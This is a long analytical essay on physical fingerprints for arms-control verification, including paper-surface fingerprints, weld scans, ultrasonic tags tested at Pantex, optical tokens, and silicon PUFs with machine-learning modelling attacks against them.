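Nakra, Wu and Wong (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of this work, trace most of the randomness to the stage of papermaking when wet pulp settles on a wire mesh and its fibres tangle. They cite error rates between about 1 in 10¹⁰ and 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody can measure rates that low by testing individual sheets, so researchers extrapolate them from much smaller samples. Like the tiny rates for the reflective particle tag, these rates describe accidental matches, not deliberate copies. Nakra, Wu and Wong found that earlier researchers often assumed that nobody could clone a paper surface, but they knew of no paper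 that had explicitly justified the assumption. The tangling of the fibres is a good reason to think that a paper mill could not make the same sheet twice, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could measure a finished sheet and reproduce its relief by other means.

Two of the same researchers and a third colleague at the University of Maryland then worked with Wong to test how such a system could fail. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Counterfeit Prevention Systems Utilizing Physically Unclonable Surface Features* (Nakra, Rashid and colleagues, December 2025) describes how they forged the digital reading without making any paper. Their attacker controlled the software that takes the reading, could see the similarity score that the server returned, and owned other sheets of the same type of paper. Depending on the method, the forged readings passed as the enrolled sheet in 50 to 100 per cent of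 attempts. They tested only four enrolled sheets, but the attacks took far fewer queries than the ten trillion or more that random guessing would need.

The attack is emulation. A treaty inspector who brings the reader and compares the results at home gives the host neither the software nor a score to learn from. If the comparison is done on site, it would be sensible to hide the exact score from the host's escort. Nakra and colleagues did not test a physical forgery because they assumed nobody could make one.

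They also damaged genuine sheets, using a phone to take the new readings. Before the damage, one of the two parts of the tilt map had an average correlation of 0.46 with its reference. The effects on the average were large:

| Damage to the genuine sheet | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Scratches over 25 per cent of the area | 0.16 |
| Ballpoint pen over 5 per cent | 0.20 |
| Ballpoint pen over 25 per cent | 0.09 |
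| Random crumpling, then ironing | 0.03 |

A reading had to score 0.3 to pass in the forgery experiment, and every row of the table is below that. The tests used only two sheets for each type of damage, but the results contrast sharply with the laser team's results for crumpled paper. The reading method probably explains much of the difference, since crumpling stops the software from lining up the photographs correctly. A claim that a surface fingerprint survives rough handling therefore applies only to the reading method and type of damage tested.

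Someone with a pen or a key could therefore commit the false-alarm fraud that worried Fetter and Garwin. In 2024, Nakra, Wu and Wong thought such damage would be obvious to the eye and could serve as a warning. But according to the 2025 study, people could mistake light scratches, folds and smudges for signs of ordinary handling.

### Welds and cylinders

Nuclear inspectors have a use for surface fingerprints that is closer to arms control. They need to know that a sealed container of nuclear material is the one they saw before and that nobody has opened it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed laser scanners that measure the shape of a container's surface. At one working plant, it tested a scanner that recognises cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, as they move between areas.

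A weld is a good place to take the fingerprint, because anyone who cuts the container open there has to weld it shut again and will leave a different pattern. *Container Weld Identification using Portable Laser Scanners* describes a portable instrument that measures welds with micrometre accuracy. The paper assumes that a weld has a unique shape that "cannot be copied or forged", as does *A Laser Range Imaging System for Verifying the Identity and Integrity*, which describes another of the centre's instruments.

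The work at the American laboratories gives some reason to doubt it. Sandia had already copied a stainless steel weld to test an earlier proposal for weld fingerprints. When Palm and De Volpi compared electron microscope images of the weld and the copy, they saw that every feature of the copy was a little too broad. Sandia had formed both the mould and the copy from liquids. Argonne's gold-vapour copies showed little of this broadening at a similar magnification, where each pixel would have covered about a quarter of a micrometre, a finer scale than a scanner that measures to a micrometre can resolve.

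This doesn't prove that a forged weld would pass. Argonne's copies were fragile gold foils, and a host would need a strong metal weld of the right shape on a container that still held together. But the difficulty would be in making that weld, since a scanner of this accuracy might not detect the errors that revealed Argonne's copies.

### Listening to the material below the surface

Sound can reach detail inside an item that neither a mould nor a laser can. The ultrasonic intrinsic tag, which Pacific Northwest began to develop in 1989, is a small area of the item that an inspector scans with a probe. The probe sends a short pulse of sound into the material and detects the echoes. In the composite casing of a rocket motor, the sound scatters from fibres and irregularities in the resin between them. In metal, it scatters from the boundaries between crystal grains. A layer of gel carries the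 sound from the probe into the item, because very little would get through an air gap.

Echoes from deeper material take longer to return, so the instrument records one layer below the surface by keeping only the echoes that arrive within a chosen window of time. It measures their strength, moves the probe slightly and repeats the process until it has a grid of values, which it displays as an image. Many small echoes overlap at each point and strengthen or cancel one another, so the image does not show individual grains. Its pattern depends on exactly where all the grains are and exactly where the inspector puts the probe.

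Good, Simpkins and colleagues (2003), in *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament*, explain how the software compares two images. It subtracts each image's average from its pixels and divides the results by their standard deviation, so that a generally stronger signal makes no difference. It then aligns the images and adds up the differences between them, pixel by pixel. The total is scaled so that two identical images score 0 and two unrelated ones are expected to score 1. Any score below 0.6 counts as a match. If the differences are squared, as the name "mean squared distance" implies, the score is

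d = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / 2N = 1 − r

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the scaled values of pixel i, N is the number of pixels and r is the correlation between the images. A threshold of 0.6 therefore accepts any pair with a correlation above 0.4. Real readings of the same spot score above 0 because of noise and small errors in position.

### What happened to the ultrasonic tag in START

Pacific Northwest built its first complete instrument in 1991 and demonstrated it on an inert first stage of the American MX missile and on an inert SS-20 that the Soviet Union supplied. As Fuller remembered it, this was one of the two tags the military then readied for deployment.

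Hill and colleagues, who tested the instrument, give a much less favourable account. Samples of fibreglass and graphite composite gave unique images, and the estimated chance of accepting the wrong sample was very low. But the chance of rejecting the right one was "higher than desired", because the result was very sensitive to the scanner's position, especially on fibreglass. Nobody knew whether the fingerprint would stay the same over long periods or in different conditions. After the tests, Pacific Northwest itself recommended that the Department of Energy archive the system, and the Defense Nuclear Agency did not proceed to an industrial version.

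The later paper by Good and colleagues fits Hill's account of the hardware better. They worked at Pacific Northwest and had good reason to present the tag's history favourably, but they also describe the 1991 instrument as a laboratory prototype. They credit Fuller with speeding up the work so that the tag would be ready if the negotiators chose it.

Research continued after the decision to archive the system. The Defense Nuclear Agency funded a new model for use on metal, which Pacific Northwest demonstrated on an inert cruise missile in March 1993. In 1998 the laboratory delivered a more portable model to a Russian institute at Obninsk, which was to test it on the steel sheaths of nuclear fuel assemblies.

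### The blind test at Pantex

In September 2002 the Pacific Northwest team took another new model to Pantex, the plant in Texas where the United States takes nuclear weapons apart, to test whether ultrasound could identify a weapon without a label. Pantex supplied trainers for the B61 bomb, which are realistic units with no explosives or nuclear material. An aluminium frame fitted against the two lifting lugs on each trainer and held the probe to within half a millimetre of the same place. The frame did not fit one of the six trainers, so the team enrolled the other five, taking two readings of each.

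In a first trial, someone covered the label on one trainer and the operator tried to identify it. The operator took two readings and compared each with all ten references, which gave 20 comparisons. All 16 comparisons with the wrong trainers correctly came out as non-matches. The other four should have matched, but two failed, with scores of 0.622 and 0.697. The operator still named the right trainer, because no other came as close. The trial was not fully blind, because nobody had moved the trainers and the operator could tell roughly where in the row this one stood.

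The next day Pantex staff chose a trainer, covered its label and moved it about 20 metres away, out of sight of the others. The operator took one reading and compared it with the same ten references. The two comparisons with the chosen trainer scored 0.313 and 0.469, while the eight with other trainers scored between 0.97 and 1.07. All ten decisions were correct, and Good and colleagues concluded with "high confidence" that the system could authenticate an item.

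Ten correct decisions are too few to support that much confidence. If the true error rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of making ten without a mistake is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.26, so a system that is wrong 26 per cent of the time would still get all ten right in about one set of ten in twenty. The rates for each kind of error are even less certain because they rest on fewer decisions. By the same standard, the false acceptance rate could be as high as 31 per cent after eight correct non-matches, and the false rejection rate as high as 78 per cent after two correct matches.

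Even these limits make the system look more reliable than the test can show, because the ten decisions all used one reading of one trainer and so were not independent. If the operator had placed the probe badly, both matches might have failed together. In effect, the operator picked the right trainer out of five, which would happen 20 per cent of the time by guessing.

The scores are more encouraging than the number of decisions. In the second trial, the worst match scored 0.469 and the closest non-match scored 0.969. In the first trial the gap was much narrower, from 0.697 to 0.790. Good and colleagues pointed out that a threshold of 0.75 would have avoided every error in both trials, but they could only know that after seeing the scores. With the threshold they had set, the system rejected the right trainer in two of six comparisons over the two days. Hill and colleagues had found the same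 weakness a decade earlier.

Good and colleagues were concerned about noise at Pantex, where matches generally scored between 0.3 and 0.4, when about 0.1 was more typical. They did not know the cause. An aluminium plate they had brought to check the instrument scored between 0.09 and 0.32 over more than nine months, so the instrument had not broken down. They also scanned an inert W56, a missile re-entry vehicle, and got scores of 0.008 and 0.034 after lifting the probe off and putting it back. These results point to the frame or the curved surface of the B61 as the likely source of the noise, and Good and colleagues recommended testing the frame on a mock-up. Since Pantex had only one W56 to scan, its low scores show that the reading was repeatable but not that it was unique.

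The Pantex test measured whether the instrument could tell five genuine trainers apart, which is easier than detecting a forgery, and nobody tried to deceive it. The test also left open whether Pantex could use the instrument on a live weapon. For that, the team still needed a liquid that was safe on the weapon's surface and would pass an electrical test, and then a full nuclear safety study.

### A faster probe

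Much of the trouble came from having to hold a bulky mechanical scanner still while it moved its probe over the surface. Good, Tanner and colleagues (2016), in *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification*, replaced it with a phased array, a row of small ultrasound elements that steers the beam electronically, much like a hospital probe. The new reader had no moving parts, was 80 per cent lighter and took a reading in less than a second, 98 per cent less time than before. The team used it to sort five stainless steel specimens correctly by their ultrasonic images.

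The reading takes less than a second, so the operator's hand has little time to slip. But the inspector still has to find the same spot years later, and the test used only five specimens, no more than Pantex had. Other groups have proposed similar readings for nuclear materials. Sednev, Lider and colleagues at Tomsk Polytechnic University suggested identifying a spent nuclear fuel cask by its internal structure, including its weld. Bunch, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Supporting Technology for Chain of Custody of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*, included ultrasonic images among possible identifiers for warheads on their way to dismantlement. They noted that the physical limits of such methods often mean they collect little or no classified information.

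### Surface or interior

A surface is easier to read than internal grain. A laser can scan it without contact and a phone can photograph it, while ultrasound needs gel, close contact and careful positioning. But a surface is also exposed to weather and to the host, who can spoil it in seconds with a key or a pen. To change the grain inside a metal casing, a host would have to heat, bend or cut it, which would be harder to explain as normal wear. Interior features are probably also more durable because they are less exposed, though the evidence is thin. The longest published check at Pacific Northwest covered nine months and used a metal plate, not a weapon in service.

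A forger also cannot take a mould of the interior, and reproducing it exactly would mean placing a great many grains or fibres in three dimensions. But a copy need not be exact to pass the ultrasonic reader. At 20 megahertz, a frequency that suits metals, the type of sound wave used has a wavelength of about 0.16 millimetres in steel. This is some five thousand times the width of a pixel in Argonne's electron microscope images, so ultrasound misses most of the fine structure. A forger would need only a material, or a device hidden under the surface, that returned echoes with a correlation of 0.4. Argonne attacked the tag during the START programme, but Fuller doesn't say whether it tried anything like this. Preferring the interior to the surface is reasonable, but nobody has published a measurement of how hard the interior is to forge.

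Both kinds of fingerprint are hard to transfer, since the host would have to cut a piece out of one item and fit it invisibly into another. Their more serious weakness is that they identify only the piece of material the inspector reads. Nakra and colleagues had to assume that nobody could separate a medicine from its packaging, because otherwise a counterfeiter could put fake pills in a genuine box. Similarly, the instrument identified the Pantex trainers by their casings, although they held no explosives or nuclear material, and it would identify a real B61 casing just as well after the host had emptied it. An inspector would need a separate measurement, such as a radiation reading, to check whether the weapon was still inside.

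## From laser speckle to chip fingerprints, 2001 to 2007

Pacific Northwest's ultrasound probe recorded random structure already present in a casing. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ravikanth Pappu made a small object solely to hold random structure, and used its response to light as a cryptographic tool. In the doctoral thesis *Physical One-Way Functions* (2001), Pappu surveyed earlier ways of authenticating objects and found that almost all used two-dimensional patterns and none made an explicit link to cryptography. Pappu's 2003 article of the same title takes its motivating example from arms control and repeats Fetter and Garwin's list of what a treaty tag must do.

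A one-way function is easy to calculate and very hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. MIT News used this example in *New approach to secure digital information developed at MIT*, which announced Pappu's work when *Science* published it in September 2002. Pappu wanted a physical counterpart. Shining a laser through an object and photographing the result takes a moment, but building a second object that produces the same photographs, or calculating what they would show, should be impractical.

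### Glass spheres in epoxy

The token is a block of clear epoxy 10 mm square and 2.5 mm thick, filled with tiny glass spheres. Its materials cost about a penny. When a red laser shines into the block, the spheres scatter the light many times. Light waves that reach the camera by different routes reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, producing a grainy pattern called speckle. Because every part of the pattern combines light from many routes, a small change in the block or the beam changes the whole pattern.

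The camera takes a 320-by-240-pixel picture. Software then reduces the picture to a string of 2,400 bits using a Gabor transform, which measures how brightness varies at several scales and in several directions. This removes some of the noise caused by the camera and by small errors in placing the token.

Pappu lit each of four tokens in 144 ways, which gave 576 strings of 2,400 bits. Two strings from different tokens, or from one token lit in two different ways, differed on average in 50 per cent of their bits, as random strings would. When someone took a token out, handled it and read it again in the same way, 25 per cent of the bits changed. The distribution curves for the two kinds of comparison crossed at 41 per cent, so Pappu accepted a token if no more than 984 bits differed.

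The 2,400 bits are not independent, because neighbouring parts of the picture resemble each other. Pappu estimated the equivalent number of independent bits, N, from the spread of the scores. For two strings of N fair coin tosses, the fraction of positions where they differ has a variance of 1/(4N). The measured variance was 0.00107, which corresponds to an N of about 233. In principle, 233 independent bits are enough to distinguish 2²³³, or about 10⁷⁰, strings.

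The measured spread of the scores implies that a random string would pass the test about 3 times in 1,000. A genuine token would fail about once in 100 readings. Pappu also calculated that someone guessing a response would succeed about once in 2¹³⁷ tries, because 59 per cent of the 233 independent bits must be right. That greatly understates the chance of success, because it assumes that a particular 59 per cent must be right, when the test accepts any 59 per cent.

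Reading the token at several angles solves most of this problem. Pappu found that strings taken at two angles contain about twice as much independent information as a string taken at one. If an inspector averages the scores from four angles and sets the limit at 42 per cent, both error rates fall below one in a million, the standard that Hill and colleagues applied to the START tags. This assumes that errors at different angles are independent, but a token that sits crookedly in its holder could score badly at all of them.

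Pappu also drilled a hole about half a millimetre wide and 1 mm deep into a token. The new string differed from the old one in 46 per cent of its bits, so the reader would have rejected the token. One hole in one token is a limited test of tampering, but the result fits the physics, since light that passes near the hole affects the whole image.

### What the token adds to a hematite tag

Like Sandia's reflective particle tag, the token is clear resin full of random particles, and its picture changes when the light moves. But with the Sandia tag, someone who knew the position and tilt of every hematite flake could use ordinary geometry to work out which flakes would light up under each lamp, and twenty pictures captured everything the tag's reader could detect.

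Pappu's token has far more responses. Moving the beam by 0.06 mm or turning it by a tenth of a degree gave an unrelated string. Pappu counted the separate positions on the token's face and the separate angles at each one, and arrived at about 24 billion challenges.

The large number of possible challenges lets a verifier check a token through an untrusted reader. The verifier first reads the token on its own equipment, using a few hundred random challenges, and keeps the answers secret. Later it sends one of those challenges to a distant reader and compares the answer with its record. It then discards that challenge, so a recording of the exchange is useless next time. An impostor without the token must be ready to answer any possible challenge, even though the verifier has recorded only a small sample of the responses.

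That protection depends on how long the cheat has the token. Pappu estimated that recording every response would take more than three years at 10 milliseconds each and fill 32 terabytes. The full 24 billion readings would take about 7.5 years but fill only about 7 terabytes, because Pappu counted bits as bytes. An ordinary hard drive can now hold that much. Recording half the responses would not help much, since the cheat would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of having the answers to all ten of ten random challenges.

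In *unforgeable optical tokens?*, a message sent to a mailing list on the day the *Science* paper appeared, Markowitz (2002) noted that Pappu's thesis considered only an adversary with free access to the token, presumably for a limited time. A dishonest shopkeeper has a customer's bank card for only minutes, but the host under a treaty may keep the token for a decade. With a reader ten times as fast as Pappu assumed, the host could record everything in nine months. The recording would help the host only if the inspector accepted bits from the host's reader, because Pappu thought a hologram could not store enough separate patterns to fool an inspector's own laser and camera.

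A cheat might instead measure the token's internal structure and calculate its responses. Pappu estimated that a cubic centimetre contains about 10¹² blocks the size of a wavelength of light. Light follows a random path and travels about 0.1 mm between scatterings, so it needs about (2.5/0.1)² = 625 steps to cross the 2.5 mm token. A simulation that linked every pair of blocks at each step would take around 10²⁶ operations. The largest supercomputers, which can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, would need about three years to calculate each response.

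Pappu nevertheless conceded that the simulation is "not provably difficult". The estimate assumes the most literal method, but an attacker could use a cruder one because a response can pass with up to 41 per cent of its bits wrong. Measuring the structure in enough detail may be harder than simulating it.

### Three circuits

The optical token needs a laser and a very steady mount, which makes it awkward to build into other equipment. In *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (2002), Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, also from MIT, looked for the same behaviour in ordinary chips. A factory prints every chip of a design from the same masks, the stencils that define its circuits, but the wires and transistors never come out exactly alike. Gassend and colleagues estimated the random part of the variation in signal delays at 5 per cent or more. The chips still give the same results because digital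 circuits have enough slack to tolerate such differences.

Engineers had already used this variation to give each chip a fixed number. In the master's thesis *Physical Random Functions*, Gassend (2003) points out that anyone who learns that number can impersonate the chip. Gassend and colleagues wanted each chip to answer many challenges instead. They called the result a physical random function but abbreviated it to PUF, partly because PUF is easier to pronounce than PRF.

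Their first experiments used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can configure after manufacture. The first MIT design in custom silicon was the arbiter PUF, which Yu and Devadas describe in detail in *Pervasive, Dynamic Authentication of Physical Items*. A pulse starts along two tracks at the same moment. The tracks pass through 64 stages, and each bit of a 64-bit challenge sets one stage to send the two signals straight on or swap them. At the end, a small circuit called an arbiter outputs 1 if the signal on the upper track arrives first and 0 if the other does.

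If delays simply add up, the race follows a short rule:

Dᵢ = sᵢDᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the upper track's lead after stage i, and sᵢ is +1 if the stage is straight and −1 if it is crossed. The stage's own wires add a small lead, dᵢ, which differs between the straight and crossed settings. Suppose the upper signal is 2 picoseconds ahead. A straight stage that adds 1 increases the lead to 3. A crossed stage moves the leading signal to the lower track, which changes the lead to −2, and if its wires add −1, the lead becomes −3. Changing one bit of the challenge can therefore reverse the outcome.

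Sixty-four stages allow 2⁶⁴ challenges, about 18 billion billion, which is far too many to record. But under this rule 128 delay differences determine all the answers, and attackers later used that dependence to predict the answers.

A ring-oscillator PUF compares frequencies instead. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The signal can never settle, so it circulates at a speed set by the delays in the loop. Gassend's group measured the frequencies of such loops and divided one frequency by another. Suh and Devadas simplified this in *Physical Unclonable Functions for Device Authentication and Secret Key Generation* (2007). Their design counts the cycles of two supposedly identical loops and outputs one bit that records which is faster.

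A chip with 1,024 loops has 523,776 possible pairs, but the results of comparing them are not all independent. If loop A is faster than B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C. The order of the loops by speed determines every result, and there are 1,024! possible orders. The circuit can therefore supply at most log₂(1,024!), or about 8,800, independent bits.

The third design uses static random-access memory (SRAM), which most processors already contain. Each memory cell has two inverters that reinforce each other's state, so it can hold either 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the cell settles at one of these values, and tiny mismatches between its transistors usually decide which. Reading the memory before any program writes to it gives the fingerprint. Armknecht and colleagues credit two groups with first observing the effect, and consider it fairly safe to assume that the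 cells are independent. An attacker who learns the values of some cells therefore learns nothing useful about the rest, unlike with an arbiter PUF. But the number of cells limits the number of responses, so anyone who can read the memory can copy them all.

### Measuring uniqueness and reliability

Engineers judge these circuits by two averages. Uniqueness is the fraction of response bits that differ when two chips receive the same challenge, and it should be close to 50 per cent. To measure reliability, engineers give one chip the same challenge twice, and the fraction of bits that differ should be close to zero.

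Suppose three chips give these eight-bit responses:

| Chip | Response |
|---|---|
| A | 10110010 |
| B | 11010110 |
| C | 10001011 |

A and B differ in three places, A and C in four, and B and C in five. The average is four out of eight, so uniqueness is 50 per cent. If a second reading of A gives 10110011, one bit has changed, which is an error rate of 12.5 per cent. An inspector who allows one wrong bit would accept A and reject B and C.

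*Physical(ly) Unclonable Functions An introduction to Intrinsic PUFs* (2011), a set of lecture slides, gives the results that Suh and Devadas obtained from 15 FPGAs with 1,024 loops each. They compare with the optical token and with the memory measurements that Armknecht and colleagues cite as follows:

| Fingerprint | Bits that differ between different objects or chips | Bits that change on re-reading |
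|---|---|---|
| Pappu's token | 50% | 25% |
| Ring oscillators | 46.15% | 0.48%, with changes in temperature and voltage |
| SRAM | 49.97% | 3.57%, or 12% in harsh conditions |

The ring oscillators look by far the most reliable, but Suh and Devadas achieved this by selecting their comparisons. For each bit, they kept only the one of eight possible comparisons with the widest gap between the two frequencies. A small change in temperature rarely changes which oscillator is faster when the gap is wide, though it can when the gap is narrow. The SRAM figures include cells that power up as 0 or 1 almost at random, so the table compares selected bits with unselected ones.

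The ring oscillators' uniqueness is slightly below the ideal, which could help someone guess a chip's response. This is possibly because the designer's placement of the loops makes a given pair tend to give the same answer on every chip. If each bit favours one value with probability p on every chip, two chips will differ in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of their bits on average. Setting that fraction to 0.4615 gives a p of about 0.64. Someone who had studied other chips of the same design could then guess each bit correctly 64 per cent of the time, instead of 50. An average cannot show whether the bits behave like this, and fifteen chips are too few to show how similar the closest pair would be in a production run of millions.

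### A stable key from unstable bits

An inspector comparing two readings can ignore a few wrong bits, but a secret key must be exactly right, because one wrong bit changes every signature the chip makes with that key. If a chip took a 128-bit key directly from memory cells with an error rate of 3.57 per cent, it would get the whole key right only about 1 per cent of the time.

Chips solve this with helper data, extra information stored at enrolment and used later to correct errors. A simple version protects each secret bit with three memory cells. Suppose the cells read 101 at enrolment and the chip chooses 1 as its secret bit. It writes the secret three times, as 111, and marks with a 1 each position where this differs from the reading. The result, 010, is the helper data. Months later the cells read 100, with one error. The chip flips the position marked in the helper data, which gives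 110, and takes the majority to recover the secret bit, 1.

The helper data can be public. If the secret bit had been 0, the same helper data would have come from a reading of 010. When each cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the readings 101 and 010 are equally likely, so the helper data reveals nothing about the secret. But if each cell starts as 1 with probability 0.64, an attacker who sees the helper data 010 can guess that the secret is 1 and be right 64 per cent of the time. The safety of helper data therefore depends on how well the cells' randomness has been measured.

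Three cells per bit are not enough in practice. At an error rate of 3.57 per cent, each corrected bit would still be wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time, and a 128-bit key would fail in more than a third of attempts. The scheme that Armknecht and colleagues describe corrects up to 59 errors in 255 cells, which makes it far more robust, but it uses many more cells. A standard code with that capacity carries only 13 secret bits per block, so a 128-bit key needs ten blocks, or about 2,550 cells, a tiny part of a modern chip's memory.

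Temperature is the main source of error for circuits that measure delay. Gassend and colleagues warned that a rise or fall of 25°C can alter the delays appreciably. Comparing two paths on the same chip removes most of the effect, because heat slows both by similar amounts. Yu and Devadas describe this comparison as one of the key ideas in early PUF research, because it let the chip measure tiny differences without laboratory instruments. For temperature changes of around 100°C, Gassend and colleagues suggested treating the chip as two or three PUFs, with separate records for each temperature range.

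They also expected ageing to have a much smaller effect than temperature or the power supply, but gave no measurements over years of use. Years of voltage and heat slow transistors, and two supposedly identical paths may not slow equally. Dividing one frequency by another removes only the part of the change that both share. An inspector who enrols a chip at the start of a ten-year treaty would need to know how many bits will have flipped by the end, which cannot be determined from temperature tests.

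With a key, the inspector also can't tell how close a reading came to passing. If an old chip produces 59 wrong bits in a block, the code described above recovers the right key. With a few more errors, the chip may produce no key or a different one, as a counterfeit would. A direct comparison of the bits would show that the chip nearly passed, and the inspector could investigate.

### Three meanings of "unclonable"

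Researchers use "unclonable" for arrangements that put very different obstacles in front of a cheat.

An inspector can measure Pappu's token, a hematite tag or a patch of paper from outside with a trusted instrument. Rührmair's *Disorder-Based Security Hardware* gives the example of a banknote. The issuer measures the fibres in a marked spot, signs the measurement with a secret digital key, and prints both the measurement and the signature on the note. Any shop can then scan the spot and check the signature without consulting a database. The note contains no secret, so the scheme remains secure even if a forger studies the note in full detail. "Unclonable" here means that nobody can build a second object that gives a matching measurement, so the strength of the claim depends on the instrument's precision and the threshold for a match.

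An SRAM fingerprint that supplies a key is a weak PUF, so its security depends on keeping the bits secret. It may be impossible to manufacture a second memory whose cells all start up in the same states, but anyone who reads the bits can store them in an ordinary chip and calculate the same key. An inspector may therefore learn little about the key's safety from knowing that the silicon is unclonable. Because the bits can be copied, Rührmair compares the arrangement to a conventional secret key stored in a different form. Its advantages are that a chip without permanent memory can have a key, and that the key is present only while the power is on. Rührmair also cites laboratory attacks that had already read such cells and cloned them.

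A strong PUF, such as the arbiter circuit, answers so many challenges that nobody can list them all. It can reveal individual answers because the verifier never reuses a challenge. But it has to resist prediction as well as physical copying, because a program that calculates the right answers is as useful to a cheat as a copy of the chip. Gassend and colleagues thought the most plausible attack was to build such a program from observed answers, though they argued that this would be very hard.

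Their definition of a PUF requires that an attacker "who no longer has the device" cannot predict its answers. Under a treaty, the host usually still has the device, so meeting this definition does not protect against relaying.

The same object can fall into more than one of these groups. Pappu's token is an object measured from outside when the inspector brings the laser, and a strong PUF when the inspector sends challenges to someone else's reader. Even then, it is strong only if the attacker doesn't have time to record 24 billion responses. Armknecht and colleagues criticize the usual definition more broadly. It requires the number of challenges to grow exponentially with some security parameter, and they point out that nobody had proposed a practical way to show that a real device behaves like this.

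They also found no experiments to support the common assumption that tampering with a chip would noticeably change the responses of a PUF built from its ordinary circuits. The evidence is better for a coating PUF, which covers the chip with a random insulating layer and measures the layer's electrical effect with sensors underneath. Researchers have shown that it can reveal tampering with other parts of the chip. However, the coating adds a costly manufacturing step, and the number of sensors limits how much information the PUF provides.

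None of these claims follows from a theorem. Pappu was inspired by quantum money, a proposal for banknotes that contain particles in secret quantum states. Quantum mechanics rules out reliably copying an unknown quantum state, but the states are too fragile for practical banknotes. Rührmair stresses that PUFs are unclonable in a different sense, which depends on the limits of current fabrication technology. Even a forger who knew the exact position of every sphere or fibre might have no machine that could place them accurately enough.

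Armknecht and colleagues note that it is generally not known whether cloning or predicting a PUF is as hard as any recognised mathematical problem. They consider this less damaging than it sounds, because the widely used AES cipher has no such proof either. That is true, but cryptographers anywhere can attack AES with a computer and publish what they find. Testing whether someone can rebuild a physical structure takes specialised equipment, and a government that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret.

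Gassend and colleagues went further and called their circuits "manufacturer resistant", meaning that even the factory cannot make two alike. That is plausible if the factory builds the circuit as designed. Suppose each chip gives 128 independent bits and the inspector tolerates 12 errors. In a production run of a million chips, the chance that any two would pass for each other is about 4 in 100 billion. Gassend and colleagues concluded that a buyer needs to place much less trust in the manufacturer. But a factory can make two matching chips without controlling the random variation, by replacing the fingerprint circuit with one that outputs stored bits.

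## Predicting a chip's responses by machine learning, 2004 to 2026

Anyone who has seen an arbiter PUF answer enough challenges can write a program that predicts the rest and passes the verifier's test. This requires no control over the factory and no physical copy of the chip, whose wires nobody can rebuild precisely enough to reproduce their delays. The number of answers needed depends on how complicated the race between signals inside the chip is, and in the basic design it is very simple.

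### Sixty-five numbers

If the delays in a 64-stage arbiter PUF simply add up, the upper signal's lead at the finish is

Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₄Φ₆₄ + w₆₅

This is the additive delay model in the form used in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010). The weights w come from the chip's delays and never change. Each Φᵢ depends only on the challenge. It is +1 if the challenge swaps the signals an even number of times from stage i to the end, and −1 if the number is odd. The chip's response is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 if it is negative.

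For example, a chip with only three stages might have weights of 2, −1, 3 and 0.5. A challenge that swaps the signals only at the second stage reverses the sign of the first two terms. The lead is then −2 + 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the response is 1. If the challenge also swaps the signals at the third stage, the lead is 2 − 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the response is 0.

The full circuit has 128 delay differences, two for each stage, but those of neighbouring stages always enter the sum together, so only 65 weights determine the answers to all 2⁶⁴ challenges. An attacker can narrow down the weights without measuring them, because each answer shows whether a known combination of them is above or below zero. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works through a toy version with three weights, in which three answers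 are enough to guess a fourth correctly just over 70 per cent of the time.

Machine learning does the same for 65 weights. In simulations, Rührmair's group found that the number of answers needed to predict a circuit of k stages with an error rate of ε is roughly

N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1)/ε

An attacker needs an estimated 650 answers to predict the responses of a 64-stage chip with an error rate of 5 per cent. Doubling the number of stages squares the number of possible challenges but only doubles the number of answers an attacker needs.

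Software that predicts a chip's responses with an error rate of 5 per cent can pass for the chip, because about 5 per cent of a real chip's responses change when its temperature changes by 45°C. An inspector has to tolerate that many errors to accept genuine chips in both summer and winter, and so will also accept the software.

### From simulations to real chips

According to *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels*, researchers proposed the first attacks of this kind in 2004, and people thought at the time that a few simple additions to the circuit would stop them. The most popular addition was to run several chains of stages in parallel on the same challenge. The chip combines the chains' answers with an exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and an observer sees only this combined bit.

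In 2013, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, tested both designs on real chips. They built ten arbiter PUFs on FPGAs and used ten more on custom chips, and collected 200,000 answers from each. To reduce noise, they took the majority of five readings for every answer. The results were almost the same for both kinds of chip:

| Chains of 64 stages | Answers observed | Answers predicted correctly |
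|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | over 95% |
| 1 | 6,500 | over 99% |
| 3 | 19,500 | over 99% |
| 4 | 39,000 | over 99% |
| 5 | 78,000 | over 99% |

The calculation took less than a second for a single chain. The researchers could not learn six chains from their data, and estimated that doing so would take about 700,000 answers. In simulations without noise, 200,000 had been enough.

Another addition, the feed-forward design, uses the result of the race in the early stages to set some of the later stages. Trained on 50,000 simulated answers, the best of 40 attempts correctly predicted 99.4 per cent of the answers from a version with seven feed-forward loops. Real chips of that design repeat their own answers only about 90 per cent of the time, so the software would be more consistent than the chip.

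Ring oscillators are no safer if anyone can query the chip to find out which of two loops is faster. An attacker who chooses the pairs can sort all 1,024 loops by speed with roughly 10,000 comparisons and then predict every response. With pairs chosen at random, about 84,000 comparisons were enough to predict responses with 99 per cent accuracy.

These attacks hardly apply to a memory fingerprint that supplies one secret key, because the chip never outputs a series of responses on which to train a model.

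### What extra chains cost

In 2010, adding chains still looked like a good defense. The number of answers an attacker needed grew only in proportion to the number of chains, but the attack's computing time grew much faster. Rührmair's group thought that eight chains of 512 stages were practical to build and too hard for their attacks to break.

But extra chains also make the chip less reliable, because the combined answer changes whenever an odd number of chains change theirs. If each chain repeats its answer with probability r, and the errors are independent, n chains together repeat theirs with probability

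½ × [1 + (2r − 1)ⁿ]

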